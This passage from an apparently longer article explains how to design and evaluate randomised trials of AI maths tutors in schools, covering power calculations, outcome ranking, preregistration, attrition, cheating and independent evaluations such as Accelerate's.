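Students' use of chatbots outside the study would be a problem for a trial comparing AI with no AI at all. Contractor and Reyes could make that comparison because staff watched the students in a computer lab, and almost nobody in the control group used AI. Researchers can't supervise 2,000 seventh-graders at home for a year, but they can ask students in all three groups, anonymously and at least twice, how often they use chatbots for mathematics and what for. The answers will be rough, but they will show whether the groups differ.

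It is more damaging when the tutor itself spreads to the control group. Suppose the tutor adds 0.10 SD, but 30 percent of control students get the full benefit through classmates. The measured difference falls to 0.07 SD, and the trial needs about twice as many students to detect it (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2).

### Ranking the outcomes

A trial with ten equally important outcomes will probably find something to celebrate. The researchers should therefore rank them beforehand:

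| Rank | Outcome | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standardised mathematics test without AI | The following September | Decides whether the tutor worked |
| 2 | Transfer questions without AI | The same week | Shows whether students can apply the mathematics to unfamiliar problems |
| 3 | Test on the year's topics without AI | May | Helps distinguish forgetting from never having learned |
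| 4 | Usage records and ratings | All year | Help explain the result |

By September, students have had time to forget a good deal over the summer, and their eighth-grade teachers need them to know the material. Many districts already test all students then, so using those scores saves money and gives the developer no say in the questions. WestEd (2026) used a similar approach in a matched study of human tutoring by the company Air Tutors, with students' state mathematics scores a year after the tutoring as the outcome.

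A broad test may contain few questions on what the students practised, so the transfer questions are a useful second measure. Teachers who have never seen the software should write them. Ines's questions about the original price of a coat were of this kind.

Data on use and ratings can help a developer decide how to respond to a poor test result, but they can't make up for it. If students hardly opened the tutor, the developer should change how it offers help. If they used it often and still learned nothing extra, the help itself is probably at fault. In the Chattanooga experiment, 42 percent of the students who had the AI and had to get three answers in a row right typed at least one substantive message about mathematics. Low use is therefore a less likely explanation for the experiment's small effects than for Khanmigo's.

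### How many schools the trial needs

With too few schools, a trial will probably miss a useful effect. Researchers estimate beforehand the smallest effect that their trial has a good chance of detecting. When half the schools get the software, the formula is

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(4 ÷ J) × (1 − R²) × (ICC + (1 − ICC) ÷ n)]

J is the number of schools and n is the number of students tested in each. R² is the share of the variation in final scores that earlier scores predict, assumed here to be the same between schools as within them. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between schools. If the ICC were zero, schools would differ only by chance, and 2,000 students in 40 schools would be as informative as 2,000 students assigned individually.

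The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80 percent of such trials to produce a significant estimate.

Suppose the ICC is 0.15 and earlier scores predict 60 percent of the variation. For 40 schools with 50 students each, the formula gives

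2.8 × √[(4 ÷ 40) × 0.40 × (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 50)] ≈ 0.23 SD

A trial that tests 50 students in each of 40 schools and uses their earlier scores could detect an effect no smaller than 0.229 SD, but mathematics software usually adds 0.05 to 0.20 SD. Testing 100 students per school would lower the detectable effect only to 0.223 SD, because the differences between schools would remain. Doubling the number of schools would lower it to 0.16 SD. Without the earlier scores, the detectable effect with 40 schools would rise to 0.36 SD, and the trial would need 100 schools to get back to 0.23 SD.

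| What the researchers randomise | Students | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 schools | 2,000 | 0.23 SD |
| 80 schools | 4,000 | 0.16 SD |
| About 210 schools | 10,500 | 0.10 SD |
| 1,000 single students | 1,000 | 0.11 SD |
| About 1,250 single students | 1,250 | 0.10 SD |

When students are assigned individually, the last bracket in the formula becomes 1 and J becomes the number of students. The 20 software schools have 1,000 students, so the smallest effect the trial can detect is about 0.11 SD for adding the AI, compared with 0.23 SD for the software. Assigning whole schools to all three groups would require about 315 schools to detect an effect of 0.10 SD in each comparison.

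The 40 schools can therefore learn a fair amount about the AI but perhaps not enough about the package. They could recruit more schools or, where few teachers work across grades, randomise grades within schools as the Tennessee trial did. That trial's analysis plan, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), assumed 56 groups of about 46 students, an ICC of 0.095 and an R² of 0.58. With these values, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.16 SD, or 3.8 percentile points. The trial was much more precise than planned. Its standard error was 0.6 points, so it could detect an effect of about 1.7 points. Comparing grades within the same school probably helped a lot, because it removes most of the differences between schools.

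### Writing the plan down first

Before the trial starts, the researchers should post a dated plan on a public registry. It should name the main outcome, the calculation that will produce the headline result, the rules for excluding participants from the analysis and the subgroups they will examine. They can still change the plan later, but readers will be able to see that they did.

A trial's registration date matters because it can show whether the researchers made their plan before they had results. *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), the registry entry for the Tennessee trial, dates from April 2024, before the first school year began. The detailed plan is dated 13 May 2026, when scores were in for four of the five terms. *NUMI* (2026), the registry entry for the Chattanooga experiment, dates from 24 May 2026, seven weeks after students took the last test. The researchers may well have written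 their plans before looking at any results, but the dates don't prove that they did.

Registering a single main outcome also makes it harder for others to choose the result they prefer. The Tennessee plan made students' percentile rank at the end of each term the main outcome. The program raised that rank by 1.3 points, or about 0.04 SD per term. Khan acknowledges that the figure he prefers, 0.14 SD, comes from a secondary analysis.

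Subgroup results need particular care. Ines's principal might ask whether the AI helps weaker students more. If the smallest average effect a trial can reliably detect is 0.11 SD, the effects on the weaker and stronger halves would have to differ by about 0.22 SD for the trial to reliably detect the difference. Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of false positives. Ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent significance level have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. Researchers should name two or three subgroups in the plan, give a reason for each, and treat any other subgroup finding as an idea to test in the next trial.

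### Missing students and cheating

Everyone in the original groups should take the September test, including students who gave up on the tutor. Some will miss it because they have moved away or are ill. If the groups lose similar numbers of similar students, the main effect is a less precise estimate. But suppose the AI group loses an extra 5 percent of its students, who would have scored 1 SD below the rest. Its average would then rise by about 0.05 SD, half the size of a 0.10 SD effect, without anyone learning more.

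Researchers should report how many students in each group missed the final test and how well those students had scored before. They should also calculate how badly the missing students would have had to score to cancel the result. A make-up session for absent students is probably cheaper than recruiting enough extra schools to replace them.

Cheating on the test could make the tutor look better or worse, depending on which group does more of it. Contractor and Reyes put dividers between the computers, had students put their phones away and shuffled the order of the questions and answers, but still found some cheating on the first test. A paper test supervised by someone from another school would be better. The markers also shouldn't know which group a student was in.

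### Accelerate's evaluations

A group that doesn't profit from the tutor should hold the test scores and run the analysis. The developer can supply usage records and check the report for factual errors, but should not be able to delay or block publication. The nonprofit Accelerate is trying something like this. Its *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes independent evaluations of AI tools in 2025–26 with about 21,000 students in 14 states. Developers and districts agreed to take part before they knew the results, and Accelerate promised to publish a summary of every study, including the disappointing ones.

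A developer can still publish its own figures before an independent analysis is released. Goblins posted a preview of its analysis of the Arizona scores while the University of Maryland's study was still forthcoming.

The evaluations in this first round compared users with similar students instead of assigning anyone at random. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) shows how much that matters. It evaluated LitLab, which listens to children reading aloud and scores their accuracy and speed. Eighteen teachers in nine Arkansas elementary schools volunteered to use LitLab for just under 14 weeks. Their students scored 0.38 SD higher than matched students on the state literacy test (plausible range 0.15 to 0.60).

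The evaluators registered their plan before seeing results and used a test that neither they nor LitLab had written. But the only starting score was a rating of "ready" or "at risk", so two matched children could have started at very different reading levels. The teachers who volunteered may also have been better at teaching reading. The evaluators left out 80 of the children who used LitLab, mostly white second-graders, because they found no close match for them.

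They had also registered scores on specific reading skills as their main outcome, but switched to the overall score because the skills differed by grade. All nine skill estimates were positive, but none was significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The switch was reasonable, but they could have avoided it by checking that every grade had a comparable score before registering the outcome.

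The median child used LitLab for 255 minutes, about half the planned amount. If LitLab caused the whole gain, it added about 0.09 SD per hour, more than ten times the rate for mathematics practice in Tennessee. Young children make fast progress in reading, but some of the gain probably came from the teachers. Accelerate calls the direction of the result credible and its size less certain. The direction seems less certain than Accelerate suggests, because stronger teachers and imprecise matching could together explain much of the gap.

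Accelerate's second round, in 2026–27, has 11 organisations, according to eKidz (2026), a participating developer. It includes at least one randomised trial. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes plans to run the trial for a year in middle schools in two districts, with at least 500 students. Under the same assumptions as before, randomising 500 students individually would allow the trial to detect an effect as small as about 0.16 SD. If the researchers randomise 20 classes of 25 instead, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.34 SD, and the trial will probably find nothing significant even if the tutor is quite good.

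Such a result is still worth publishing if the report gives the range. If the 40-school trial estimates that the software adds 0.05 SD, with a range of −0.11 to 0.21, "no significant effect" would be true, but a school shouldn't read it as "no effect". Pooling several such trials could give a useful answer, but not if the only ones published are those that got favorable results by chance. Accelerate has funded at least one published study with a disappointing result, the reading trials in which Robinson and colleagues raised use but not achievement.

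### When the tutor changes during the trial

Developers may reasonably object that their tutor will have a new model long before the September test, so the trial results will apply to a product that no longer exists. Freezing the tutor for a year would make the results easier to interpret, but schools would be testing a worse tutor than the one they could buy.

The developer can update the tutor during the trial if it keeps a dated record of the model, its instructions and the screen layout. The record should show which version each student had on each day. Oreopoulos and Low knew the exact date Khanmigo's chat window began to open by default, so they could test whether the change mattered by comparing students' messages before and after it.

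It also helps to test a design principle, such as requiring students to attempt a problem before the AI explains it, instead of a brand. The principle will still be worth testing when the current model is obsolete. The result could change with a better model, since students may get more from better explanations, but it is likely to hold longer than a finding about one version of one product.

Short trials can check whether a tutor's effect on learning has changed. A developer could randomise a few hundred students for two weeks after each major update and test them a month later. The Chattanooga researchers are combining short and long trials. They ran a one-period experiment in March, and in August they registered *AI Tutoring After Mistakes* (2026), a year-long randomised trial of the same software in remedial sessions.

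Developers who want to rely on a quick measure need evidence that changes that improve it also improve later scores. A correlation between students' results on the two isn't enough, because able students will do well on both whatever the tutor does. The evidence has to come from a series of randomised comparisons, each with a quick result and a delayed one. With ten comparisons, the correlation between the two sets of effects must be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Ten trials is a lot for one company, but several developers could pool theirs. One quick measure, three-in-a-row success, has already failed this check once, in Chattanooga.

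### What a school can do with less money

A large trial need not be prohibitively expensive. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, offers up to $200,000 for a full trial of AI. At Khanmigo's price of $15 per student, licences for 50 students in each of the 105 schools assigned to use the software would cost about $79,000, and a test the schools already give can serve as the outcome measure. Persuading 210 schools to accept random assignment is probably harder than paying for the software.

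A school shouldn't give the tutor to one class and compare it with another, because the difference between two teachers could easily be larger than the effect of the tutor. A school that randomises 200 students individually could detect an effect of about 0.25 SD, but it would need to work with five or six other schools of that size to have enough students to detect 0.10 SD.

The school can detect a smaller effect with the same 200 students if each student uses the AI for one topic but not another. Half use the AI for percentages and the software alone for negative numbers, and the other half do the reverse. A month later, everyone takes a paper test on both topics. Each student serves partly as her own comparison, so if scores on the two topics correlate at 0.6, the school could detect an effect of about 0.18 SD. This works only if the AI's help with one topic doesn't carry over to the other.

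All this requires turning the AI off for some students while leaving the exercises on, so a school should ask the developer for this option before signing a contract. If the developer refuses, the school can choose by lottery which classes start using the tutor in September and which in January, then test all of them just before the January group starts.

A school without time to run a trial can give its students a short paper test, without AI, a month after each unit. The scores won't show whether the tutor affected learning, but if most students can't calculate a percentage change after the tutor reported that they had mastered it, the school will know those reports were wrong.
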